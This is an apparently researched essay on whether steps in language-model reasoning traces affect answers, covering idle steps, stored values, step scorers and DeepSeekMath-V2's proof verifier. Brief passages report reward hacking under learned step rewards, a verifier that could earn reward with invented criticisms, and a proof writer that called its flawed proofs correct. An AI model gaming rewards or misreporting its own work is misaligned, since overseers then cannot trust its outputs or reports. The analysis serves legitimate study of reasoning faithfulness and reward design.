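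They also deleted steps from finished traces and asked the model to answer again. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. Then they trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of its own shortened traces. It still got 88% of the MATH test problems right, and its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the new traces are about 67% as long as the originals, so the reduction is only about a third.

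### When an idle step is only apparently idle

The test makes some useful steps look as if they have no effect, because it stops the trace right after the step. In the manatee problem, the second of five calculations gives 21 manatees per salt marsh, and the final answer is 14. Suppose a model can't do the remaining calculations without writing them down. Right after the second line, it would give 14 a low probability whether the line contained 21 or 22, so the line would score close to 0, even though the model would need it to write the next lines correctly. This may be one reason later steps scored higher on average.

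Deleting steps from a finished trace has a similar weakness. If we delete "21 manatees" but leave the line that ends in 14, the model can just copy the 14. The training result is better evidence, because the retrained model had to write its own shorter traces and was just as accurate. So about a third of the original text wasn't needed for problems of that difficulty.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for idle text by comparing when each of nine open models settled on the correct answer with when its trace first stated that answer. They estimated when a model had settled using the logit lens, which converts its hidden states into probabilities for the next word. Across seven sets of problems, the two agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps. On mathematics, agreement ranged from 53% to 74%, depending on the model.

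In 58.0% of the mismatches, the estimate had stopped changing while the trace continued with what looked like further reasoning. Li and colleagues report that the model's answer never changed during these steps, but this nearly follows from how they defined the steps. Replacing the text of such steps is a more independent test, and it changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance variation. The estimate also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that had settled on a wrong answer would look undecided.

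Writing the trace may still have been useful. Li and colleagues found that traces tended to help accuracy more in the settings where the timing matched less well. A model might need the first ten lines of a trace to find the answer and then write twenty more that it doesn't need.

A partial result that the model truly never uses fails Shea's condition in that trace, though on Millikan's account it could still get its content from lines of the same form in longer problems. The case for content is weaker for an unused lemma, because nothing the model does on that question settles whether the false lemma is about 16 or 8.

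Whether a case split affects the answer depends on the question. The even case doesn't change the count for n² − 1 if the model already assumes that even numbers fail, but the count for n³ − n depends on it. Shifting numbers can't test the step "suppose n is odd", because the step contains no numbers. Deleting the step is also a crude test, since the next line, about consecutive even numbers, usually makes clear which case is meant. Changing "odd" to "even" would be more informative.

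### Steps that store a value

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply multi-digit numbers and to find the largest total along a path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The steps are mostly numbers that later steps need. In the grid task, for example, the trace lists the largest total for reaching each cell.

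Without a trace, the model had trouble with three-digit multiplication and failed completely on longer numbers. With one, it was nearly perfect. To find out whether the model used the numbers in its trace, Zhu and colleagues did the following:

1. They replaced one number in the trace with a random number of the same length.
2. They deleted everything after it and let the model continue from there.
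3. They compared the result with what a program calculated would follow from the replacement.

The third part required the answer to change in the way the new number implied. This makes the experiment a much better test of content than checking whether the answer changes at all, since almost any disturbance could change an answer.

In one example, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7. It began with 3 × 7 = 21, so it wrote 1 and carried 2. Zhu and colleagues changed the carry to 4. The next calculation is 9 × 7 = 63, and adding 4 gives 67 instead of 65, so the next digit should be 7 instead of 5. The model gave 59471 instead of the correct 59451. Its later processing was sensitive to the altered number and used it as a carry, and the wrong value led to a wrong product. This meets both of the conditions Williams describes.

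The replacement didn't always have the expected effect, and it failed more often in multiplication than in the grid task. The most common reason was that the model took a shortcut. In one problem, the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000, and Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed correctly, but the model still wrote the old result for the whole line, apparently by copying 7967 and adding zeros. A step can therefore meet Shea's condition for some later processing and still have no effect on the answer.

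The wording around the numbers mattered much less. When Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "Calculate", "digit" and "carry" from the training traces, the model did as well as before, or better. They kept headings such as "3773*20", which identify the part of the problem that the next lines belong to. They also replaced each stored result in the trace with a single vector that encoded its digits, which made almost no difference in multiplication, although accuracy fell by 9% on some of the larger grids.

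Researchers can also find stored values in models that write no trace. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies two such models, Coconut and CODI, both built on GPT-2, a small, old model. Before answering, each model produces six vectors and feeds them back to itself. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each vector into its ten most likely words or numbers and searched these for the numbers of a known solution in the right order.

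A search of the models' vectors found a complete solution for 93% of Coconut's right answers and 71% of CODI's, counting the numbers in the question as available. For wrong answers the figures were 36% and 24%. Solutions to other problems turned up in at most 7% of the right answers, even with five tries, so the matches weren't just luck. The rate fell as solutions got longer, in Coconut from 99% at two steps to 38% at five. These results suggest that the models calculated the intermediate values. But finding a value in a vector doesn't prove that the answer depends on it, and the search can only find solutions that someone has already written down.

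When Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed all six vectors from Coconut and CODI, the models usually gave the same answers on two sets of logic puzzles. A version of GPT-2 that wrote its steps in words needed nearly its whole trace on the arithmetic problems. Small models seem to write few unnecessary steps on problems that are hard for them, much as the arithmetic models in iGSM needed their traces only on long problems.

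Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found that strings of dots, used as filler tokens, could replace readable steps on some tasks. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model stores intermediate results in its hidden states at the positions of the dots. If so, deleting the dots would make the model perform worse, even though they have no meaning as text. So when deleting a step makes a model perform worse, the model may have lost only room to compute. Altering the step while keeping its length is a better test of whether the words matter.

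Partial results fit this picture of storage best. If anything in a trace has content for the model, the carry in 8493 × 7 does. A lemma stores a rule, and to test whether the model uses it as a rule, we would have to alter the lemma and then ask about something that follows from it. If we changed "8 divides n² − 1" to "10 divides n² − 1" and the model still answered 15, that would show only that this question didn't need the lemma. In a case split, the trace stores which case is being considered, much as the heading "3773*20" does in the multiplication.

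Models seem to keep track of what kind of step they are writing. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, sorted steps into eight kinds, including dividing a problem into parts, recalling a formula and doing arithmetic. They could distinguish the kinds better using the hidden states of Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B than using the words alone. Such a state could carry forward the information that a case is still open, but their comparison doesn't test whether the answer depends on that state.

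### False steps that the model corrects silently

Suppose a trace contains the claim that there are 17 odd numbers from 1 to 30, and the model then answers 15. The model may never have used that line, or it may have corrected 17 to 15 without writing the correction down. The answer is the same in both cases, and so is the score Zhao and colleagues would give the line. Their altered numbers are errors that a good model should reject, so some of the steps they call decorative may be ones the model read and corrected.

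Their experiments with hidden states count somewhat against this. They took the average difference between the hidden states of high-scoring and zero-scoring steps and added it to the hidden states of an altered step that had not kept the model from the right answer. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this turned up to 55% of the right answers on one competition set into wrong ones, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. It also increased the model's attention to the step, which suggests that the model had been ignoring the altered step and that the change made the model use it. However, Zhao and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, whether or not it followed from the altered numbers, and the effect was much weaker in a Llama model (17.6%).

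Li and colleagues class 5.2% of their mismatches as silent error correction, where the estimate of the model's answer disagrees with the trace and later agrees again. We would expect this timing from an unspoken correction, but they didn't check that the trace contained an error. Right answers reached despite a false step, like seven in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, are no better as evidence, because the model may not have used the step. A more direct test would insert several different errors in the same place and look for signs that the model responds to each, such as lower confidence or a change in its hidden states. As one hint of such a response, Jeong and colleagues report that the patterns distinguishing the kinds of step weaken when a step contains a factual error.

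A model that silently corrects a partial result is sensitive to it. To replace 17 with 15, the model must in some way treat the line as an incorrect count of the odd numbers. So even though the false step never influences the answer, it has content, unlike an idle step with the same words.

Silent correction is less clear with lemmas, because a model that writes "16 divides n² − 1" and then reasons as if it had written 8 may be using that sentence to mean 8, in which case it has corrected nothing. With a case split, silent correction would mean supplying a missing case. A model that considers only odd n in the question about n³ − n but answers 18 must have included the even values 8, 16 and 24 without writing a step that does so.

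### Training a model to recover

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model to recover from false steps by rewarding only its final answer. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 500 competition problems, some of which came with an unfinished solution containing one deliberate error.

They then tested the model on 100 new problems, each with a flawed first step. One of these steps gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, which is the right formula with its fraction inverted. For the seven-sided polygon in the question, it gives 252 degrees instead of about 129. The model trained on flawed starts solved 24% of these problems, compared with 19% for a model given the same training on ordinary problems and 20% for the untrained model. Both trained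 models solved 41% of ordinary problems.

Amjith and colleagues conclude that training on flawed starts improves recovery and that ordinary training makes models slightly more easily misled. But with 100 problems, the standard error of the difference between 24% and 19% is almost 6 points, so neither conclusion is reliable. The much larger drop from 41% to about 20% suggests that an early false step about method strongly affects a small model, though the two sets of 100 problems may not have been equally hard.

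It is also unclear from the training whether recovery happens silently. The model was instructed to correct any errors it noticed, so it may have corrected them in writing. It gets the same reward whether it writes "that formula is upside down" or uses the right formula without comment, so a final-answer reward can teach a model to recover from false steps without teaching it to say that they were false.

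### Results on newer models

Apple found that accuracy collapsed on certain puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blamed obsolete models for this result and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. His reply doesn't directly address the experiments on idle steps, because Apple's result didn't concern whether individual steps affect the answer.

The age of the models doesn't explain those results either. The paper by Zhao and colleagues first appeared in October 2025, but its current version includes open models from 2026, and two of them, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.6-35B, wrote many decorative steps. Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model in the study by Li and colleagues, had the largest share of mismatches in which the trace continued after the answer had settled (75.4%).

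The other findings rest on older or much smaller models. Zhu and colleagues altered stored values in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the experiments with altered hidden states used models of up to 14 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat any of these experiments on GPT-5.5 or its successors because they don't have the raw traces or, for some of the tests, the hidden states.

The choice of problems is also a limitation. A model with a trillion parameters can probably solve many MATH problems with little or no writing, so it's not surprising that much of its trace on them is idle. Li and colleagues cite work by Boppana and colleagues in which traces continued after the answer was settled, especially on easier tasks. Idle steps may be rarer on problems at the limit of a model's ability, where it can't reach the answer without the values it has written down.

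## Math-Shepherd: scoring a step by how often it leads to the right answer

Altering a step tests whether a model uses it. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the step and has a model finish the solution from there several times. The step's score depends on how many of these solutions reach the right answer. The paper defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and uses the scores to train a step scorer without human labels.

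Success semantics gives nearly the same rule for steps, under which a step is true if and only if the answers drawn from it are right, given that the other steps are true. Math-Shepherd turns this into a rule a program can apply, but drops the condition that the other steps are true. A model writes those steps, and some may be false.

### Labels from completions

The method labels one step at a time:

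1. Cut a solution off straight after the step.
2. Have a model, the *completer*, finish the solution N times from there.
3. Compare the N final answers a₁, …, a_N with the right answer a\*.
4. Turn the comparison into a label y, either soft or hard.

The soft label is the share of completions that end in the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one of them does:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j=a^*), \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\,\mathbb{1}(a_j=a^*).$$

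Here 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A second model, the scorer, then learns to predict the label y from the question and the text so far. Training lowers the loss −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], where r is the scorer's prediction for a step.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 270,000 solutions to MATH. They used eight completions for each step and trained on the hard labels, mainly for convenience.

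### The counting problem again

The table applies the method to counting the integers n from 1 to 30 for which 8 divides n² − 1. The numbers of successful completions are invented.

| Step | True? | Completions that end in 15 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1) | yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n | yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n | no | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
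| There are 16 odd numbers from 1 to 30 | no | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

After the factorisation, the completer still has most of the problem to solve, and it makes a mistake in two completions. After the false lemma, it only has to rule out the even numbers and count the odd ones, so it gets 15 every time. The false step therefore scores higher than a true one. It's perhaps fairer to compare the false lemma with the true lemma that serves the same purpose, but those two tie, and they would still tie with more completions.

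The miscount does get a low soft label. But one completion happens to recount, and that is enough for a hard label of 1.

Strictly, each label scores all the text so far. The remark "30 = 2 · 3 · 5", written after the true lemma, would also get a 1, because the lemma before it already makes the answer easy. Subtracting the label before a step from the label after it would correct for this. The remark would then correctly get 0, but both lemmas, written straight after the factorisation, would each get 0.25.

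Wang and colleagues compared the labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from GSM8K. Hard labels agreed with these judgements on 86% of the steps at N = 4, but agreement fell as N grew, because more completions give a false step more chances to be labelled correct. If the completer recovers from a certain false step once in ten attempts, the chance that at least one of four completions recovers is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With eight completions, it is about 57%. Soft labels don't have this problem, and they kept moving closer to the human judgements as N grew. The training labels may have been worse, because they came from a 7-billion-parameter completer with N = 8, whereas the 86% figure came from a 70-billion-parameter one.

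### What people counted as a good step

A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had trained a scorer to predict, after every step, whether the solution containing that step ended in the right answer. This amounts to Math-Shepherd's method with a single completion. For comparison, they trained another scorer on human labels for 9,856 steps from 1,560 solutions to GSM8K problems.

A 70-billion-parameter model trained on human solutions wrote 96 solutions to each test question. Choosing by the most common answer, 11.4% of the right answers came with a wrong step. Choosing with the scorer trained on answers cut this to 4.4%, and choosing with the one trained on human labels cut it to 3.5%. The raters disagreed too much for the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% to be meaningful.

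The answer-trained scorer also matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where they thought wrong steps were unlikely to lead to right answers.

Their own example of an exception is a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. It asks how many masks he uses every 2 days. A model trained only on final answers correctly gets 6 masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12. The calculation and the answer are right, but the sentence is nonsense. Completions from that point would nearly always end in 12, so the step would score close to 1.

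*Let's Verify Step by Step* scaled up human labelling of steps. People marked 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, in 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written for MATH problems. A neutral label could cover a step that was technically valid but a poor suggestion, so the labels partly separated truth from usefulness. A negative label could still mean either incorrect or unreasonable. Labelling stopped at the first mistake in a solution.

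The resulting scorer chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and its choices were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It clearly beat a scorer trained on answers alone, even though the answer-trained scorer had about ten times as much training data. On recent American exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained scorer.

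### Picking answers and finding errors

Wang and colleagues report that a scorer trained on their automatic labels was better at choosing among solutions to MATH problems than one trained on those human labels. They attribute this to having four times as much data, from models like the ones they were testing. ProcessBench gives the opposite result.

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models and asked people with doctoral-level mathematics to mark the first error in each, if there was one. A scorer has to find exactly that step, or recognise that the solution has no error. A scorer's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so a scorer that approves everything gets 0.

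If a solution wrongly finds x = 2 instead of 3 and then reasons correctly from 2, people can't agree on whether the later steps are correct. The benchmark stops at the first error for this reason. The same problem affects success semantics, and the rule for steps avoids it by supposing that the other steps are true.

| Source of problems | Right answers with a flawed step | F1 of Math-Shepherd's scorer | F1 of a scorer trained on human labels |
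|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 3.5% | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 29.5 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 24.8 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 23.8 | 44.3 |

The Math-Shepherd scorer has an average F1 of 31.5, and the scorer trained on human labels has 56.5. The two were built on different base models, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 28.9 for a Math-Shepherd-type scorer built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is from the same model family as the human-label scorer.

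The two tests probably disagree because one checks whether a scorer picks a solution with the right answer, while ProcessBench checks whether it can find the step a mathematician would reject. A scorer can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Completion labels estimate how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, which matches the first test.

Math-Shepherd's scorer may not stay good at choosing among solutions when a newer model writes them. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, used it to choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Its choices were right 71.9% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a single solution in which the model always took the most likely next token, and 75.8% for a majority vote. A step's usefulness depends on which model continues from it, and the scorer's training labels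 came from much weaker models.

ProcessBench's rates of right answers with flawed steps need careful interpretation. The experts also counted missing justification as an error, so some of the flawed steps may contain nothing false. They often disagreed, too, and the first three agreed on the error's location in only 47.8% of Omni-MATH solutions that had one. Zheng and colleagues added up to two more experts until three agreed, and discarded about 30% of all solutions because three never did. Still, the increase from school problems to olympiad problems is large, and it appeared in every model they tested.

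### Rescued steps and spoiled steps

Xie and colleagues also compared completion labels with the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The hard labels agreed with the human labels on 61.0% to 66.5% of the steps, depending on the completer. Larger completers didn't do better. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 65.5%, and a general model with 32 billion reached 63.1%.

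They describe two sources of error. A false step gets a high label when the completer corrects the mistake, as in the one completion that recounted the odd numbers. A true step gets a low label when the completer makes a mistake later, as in the two completions that went wrong after the factorisation. The second error follows from the missing condition in Math-Shepherd's version of the rule, since the true step's label was lowered by the false steps that came after it.

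To deal with the first error, Xie and colleagues had another model check each successful completion for a later step that explicitly corrects the one under test. Completions with such a step then count as failures. This raised agreement with the human labels for every completer, in one case from 61.0% to 71.0%. They then trained a scorer on the corrected labels and repeatedly retrained it, replacing any label that differed too much from the scorer's prediction. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 57.4, compared with 30.4 for a scorer trained on the uncorrected labels.

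This filter would catch the miscount. It wouldn't catch the false lemma, because no completion corrects the lemma, and none needs to.

Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness belongs to the reasoning itself and shouldn't depend on which model continues it. A defender of success semantics could accept this, because the theory covers every action that a belief could lead to, and eight completions of one question by one model are a very small sample of those actions. But more completions of that question by the same model wouldn't help with the false lemma.

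*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also finds that automatic labels are weak for locating errors. A scorer trained on such labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and the scorer with the best overall result had a lot of additional step-level supervision.

### Rewarding steps for their usefulness

Wang and colleagues used their scorer to train models as well as to choose answers, giving a reward after every step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. A scorer trained only on answers, which gave one reward at the end, helped less, raising accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%. Rewarding useful steps therefore improves training, at least for small models.

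Such a reward still can't teach a model to prefer the true lemma to the false one. This is easiest to see in a method by Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*. They call a solution's state "wrong" once it can no longer lead to the right answer. Let h(t) be the probability that step t puts the solution into a wrong state, given that it wasn't in one before. The probability that a solution of T steps ends right is then

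$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-h(t)\big),$$

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). With invented values of 0.1, 0 and 0.5 for the three steps of a solution, S is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45. The rewards are about −0.11, 0 and −0.69, and they add up to log 0.45.

The highest reward a step can get is therefore 0, and both the true lemma and the false one get it because they never ruin the answer. Zhang and colleagues wanted the step rewards to agree with the final answer, so they derived them from a known result about reinforcement learning, which guarantees that extra rewards of this form don't change which behaviour is best. For the same reason, the step rewards can only help a model reach the goal set by the final-answer reward faster, and can't add a preference for truth to that goal.

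Step rewards can also lead to reward hacking, as DeepSeek's researchers expected. When training with some earlier scorers, Zhang and colleagues saw the reward keep rising while accuracy fell. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using learned scorers as the main reward.

One alternative is to compare steps with a reference solution. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with GRPO. Their step reward was the share of a solution's steps whose values matched the reference calculation, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long. They mixed this reward with the final-answer reward in several proportions and also judged whether the traces were valid on 45 test questions.

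| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

The step reward gave the most right answers but the fewest valid traces. The paper's figures contradict the claim in its abstract that the step reward produced better traces than the answer reward. The model trained on the step reward alone wrote long, repetitive solutions that sometimes contradicted themselves, perhaps because a step could earn reward just by containing an expected number. Forty-five questions are too few to rank the reward mixtures, but rewarding individual steps doesn't guarantee a sound argument.

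Ye and colleagues use step scores to select training samples, not as a reward. They have the model write more attempts than they need, keep the right ones with the best average step scores and train on those, using the ordinary final-answer reward. In a test on 2,000 samples, dropping the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 65.88% of the ones with flawed reasoning. Dropping a random half would have removed about 50%, so the step scores helped only modestly.

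### A judge that learns from verdicts alone

Fan and colleagues returned to answer labels, but used a model that reasons in writing before scoring a finished solution. The model marks each step valid or invalid, then gives a verdict on the outcome. The GRPO reward depends only on the verdict, not on the step marks.

After training on 3,200 labelled solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters raised its F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7, without special training, got about 79. Two older methods, which also learn step scores from answer labels but don't write anything before scoring, reached only 28.6 and 26.7 with the same number of labels and a similar starting model. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools, the new method gained only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

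This strengthens the early finding by Uesato and colleagues that a scorer trained on answers can learn about steps. Fan and colleagues also give a condition for when it should happen. Let D be the true verdict on a solution, Y the true labels of its steps, R what the judge has taken in before it writes anything, Z its written thoughts and Pₑ the rate at which its verdicts are wrong. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

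The left side is the information about the steps that the judge's thoughts must contain. It is large when the verdict is hard to guess in advance (the first term), the judge usually gets it right (the second), and the step labels nearly determine the verdict (the third). All quantities are in bits.

Fan and colleagues consider the third term naturally small in mathematics, and ProcessBench's figures allow a rough check. Half of its solutions in each group have wrong answers, so the uncertainty about the verdict starts at 1 bit. Knowing only whether a solution contains a flaw reduces that to about 0.11 bits on GSM8K, but only to about 0.70 bits on Omni-MATH, because about a third of the flawed solutions there still end in the right answer. The full labels and the judge's first reading may reduce the uncertainty further, but the guarantee looks much weaker for olympiad problems.

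The judge still got an F1 of 80.0 on Omni-MATH, which is higher than the formula guarantees. Much of this probably comes from what the model already knew, since it scored 59.4 before training. Even then, the thoughts it wrote used words like "invalid" roughly as people do, and the reward made it apply them more carefully. This supports the view that steps get their meaning from human text and that the reward improves how well a model judges them.

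### When usefulness tracks truth

A step's usefulness depends on the question, the model that continues from it and what the solution has already established, but a statement such as "8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n" is true regardless of these. Completion labels measure usefulness fairly well. They also measure truth when false steps usually lead to wrong answers.

On harder problems, the two measures can agree more closely or less closely. On the longest arithmetic problems of Puduppully and colleagues, valid traces ended right about three times as often as invalid ones, so we could learn a lot about a step from its completion label. An olympiad problem can be hard because it requires a proof, even though its answer is a single small number. A model can then guess the number from a few small cases, or prove half of what it needs, and still get the answer right. That would explain why flawed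 steps are so common in solutions that reach the right answer on Omni-MATH.

Using a step in more ways should make the measures agree more reliably. If the completer also had to answer questions about divisibility by 16, the false lemma would lose its perfect score. This would help most with lemmas, because they apply beyond the problem in which they appear, while the value of x in one exercise usually has no use outside it.

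None of these methods tests a lemma on other questions. They always complete the original question, and its labels are easy to produce because the right answer is already known. Testing a lemma on other questions would require someone to choose questions that depend on it and to know their answers. This is easy for the false lemma, since n = 3 refutes it. But to choose that case, someone must already read the lemma as a claim about every odd number and about 16, which is the meaning that the scores were supposed to supply.

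## DeepSeekMath-V2: a model that judges written proofs

Scoring a step by its completions requires no understanding of the step. In November 2025, DeepSeek took the opposite approach with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that reads a finished proof, lists its faults and gives it a mark. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained this grader and then used its marks to reward a proof-writing model.

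### Proofs without a final value

Unlike the counting problem, "Prove that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n" has no final value that a program can check. The task states the conclusion, so every attempt can end with the right last line, whatever comes before it. If a program rewarded that line, all the attempts in a group would get 1, every advantage would be 0, and GRPO would change nothing. A question about whether a conjecture is true or false does have a final answer, but a guess would be right about half the time, and for an open problem nobody knows the answer.

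Shao and colleagues also note that a correct answer can come from flawed logic or lucky errors, as the false-lemma trace illustrates. They add that models trained on final answers are poor judges of proofs and often accept ones with obvious flaws.

### Training the verifier

They built the proof reader, which they call the verifier, as follows:

1. They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and other contests, favouring those that ask for a proof.
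2. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts tended to be short and error-prone.
3. Mathematical experts marked a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or missing details got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0.
4. The verifier read each problem and proof, wrote a summary of the faults it found, and predicted the mark.

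If an expert scores a proof s and the verifier scores it s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided its output follows the required format. A verifier that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5.

A verifier can earn this reward with wrong criticisms, just as a model rewarded only for its final answer can earn its reward with wrong working. Suppose a proof uses the false lemma that 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, and the expert gave the proof 0. A verifier could miss the false lemma, report a gap that doesn't exist, also give the proof 0, and receive the full reward.

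To deal with this, experts also marked the quality of the verifier's criticisms, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the mark. The verifier's reward then became a product:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The verifier now loses reward for inventing a fault, even if its mark is right. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier that measured this quality also supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly. The starting figure of 0.85 suggests that a verifier trained only on marks already found mostly real faults, much as the judge that Fan and colleagues trained on verdicts alone learned to find bad steps.

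### Rewarding the writer

The writer of proofs, which the paper calls the generator, has to produce a proof and then its own assessment of it in the verifier's format. Shao and colleagues added the second part because the writer tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Let s be the verifier's mark for the proof, s′ the writer's mark for its own proof, and m the quality of the self-assessment. With the layout in order, the reward is

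$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,m\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big).$$

The table shows the highest reward each combination can earn, reached when m is 1. A misleading self-assessment would probably get a lower m and so earn less than the table shows.

| Verifier's mark for the proof | Writer's own mark | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
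| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault in its proof than for hiding it, but a good proof gets a higher reward still, so its best strategy is to find and repair the faults before finishing.

Training again used GRPO, which gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. The reward therefore still doesn't single out a bad step. But a false step can now lower the mark of the whole proof, so a proof that rests on the false lemma should get a lower mark than one that rests on the true lemma.

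### Competition results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek ran a long search in which the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 assessments of each proof. It then took the 64 proofs with the highest marks, paired each with eight assessments, preferably critical ones, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 assessments or after 16 rounds.

Human experts in mathematics, not the competitions' own juries, then marked the best proofs for DeepSeek's study. The model reached gold-medal level on both the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of the six problems, and the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of the six and part of a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

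Some of the other results are weaker evidence. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, but its own verifier graded the proofs. A verifier might well give higher scores to proofs from a model trained against it.

### What a reader adds to the steps

With a verifier in the loop, training rewards steps for being correct by a reader's standard. The steps of the counting problem show how much this changes:

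- The false lemma costs marks although everything the proof needs from it is true.
- A false idle remark, such as "30 = 4 · 7", is at least a small error, so a proof that contains it shouldn't get full marks. The true remark "30 = 2 · 3 · 5" probably still costs nothing.
- "Suppose n is even" is no error in a case split, but treating n as even after the case has closed is one.

To mark any of these, the verifier has to treat "every", "divides" and "suppose" roughly as mathematicians do. In training, only R1-Zero read its own reasoning, but DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs are also read by the verifier. If the writer started using "divides" differently from us, the verifier should mark the proof down, because its marks had to agree with those of human experts.

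A step can be true and still lose marks because the writer didn't justify it. Under the grading instructions, a proof can't get a perfect mark if it cites a published result without proving it. So the reward favours steps that are both true and justified.

The claim that the verifier's understanding of mathematical English gives the steps their truth conditions could mean that a step is true if the verifier accepts it. It could also mean only that the verifier checks the steps against meanings the words already have. If the verifier accepts a step that is false by those existing meanings, the step is true on the first reading and false on the second.

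### When the writer and the verifier share an error

The writer and verifier risk making the same errors. In each round of training, DeepSeek started the writer from the latest verifier, and from the second round on, it started the verifier from a model that could both write and verify proofs. In the final system, one model writes and grades the proofs.

In the last two rounds, the models labelled new proofs in place of human markers. The verifier assessed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any criticisms. A proof got a low mark if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the criticisms, and a 1 if no assessment found a real fault. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

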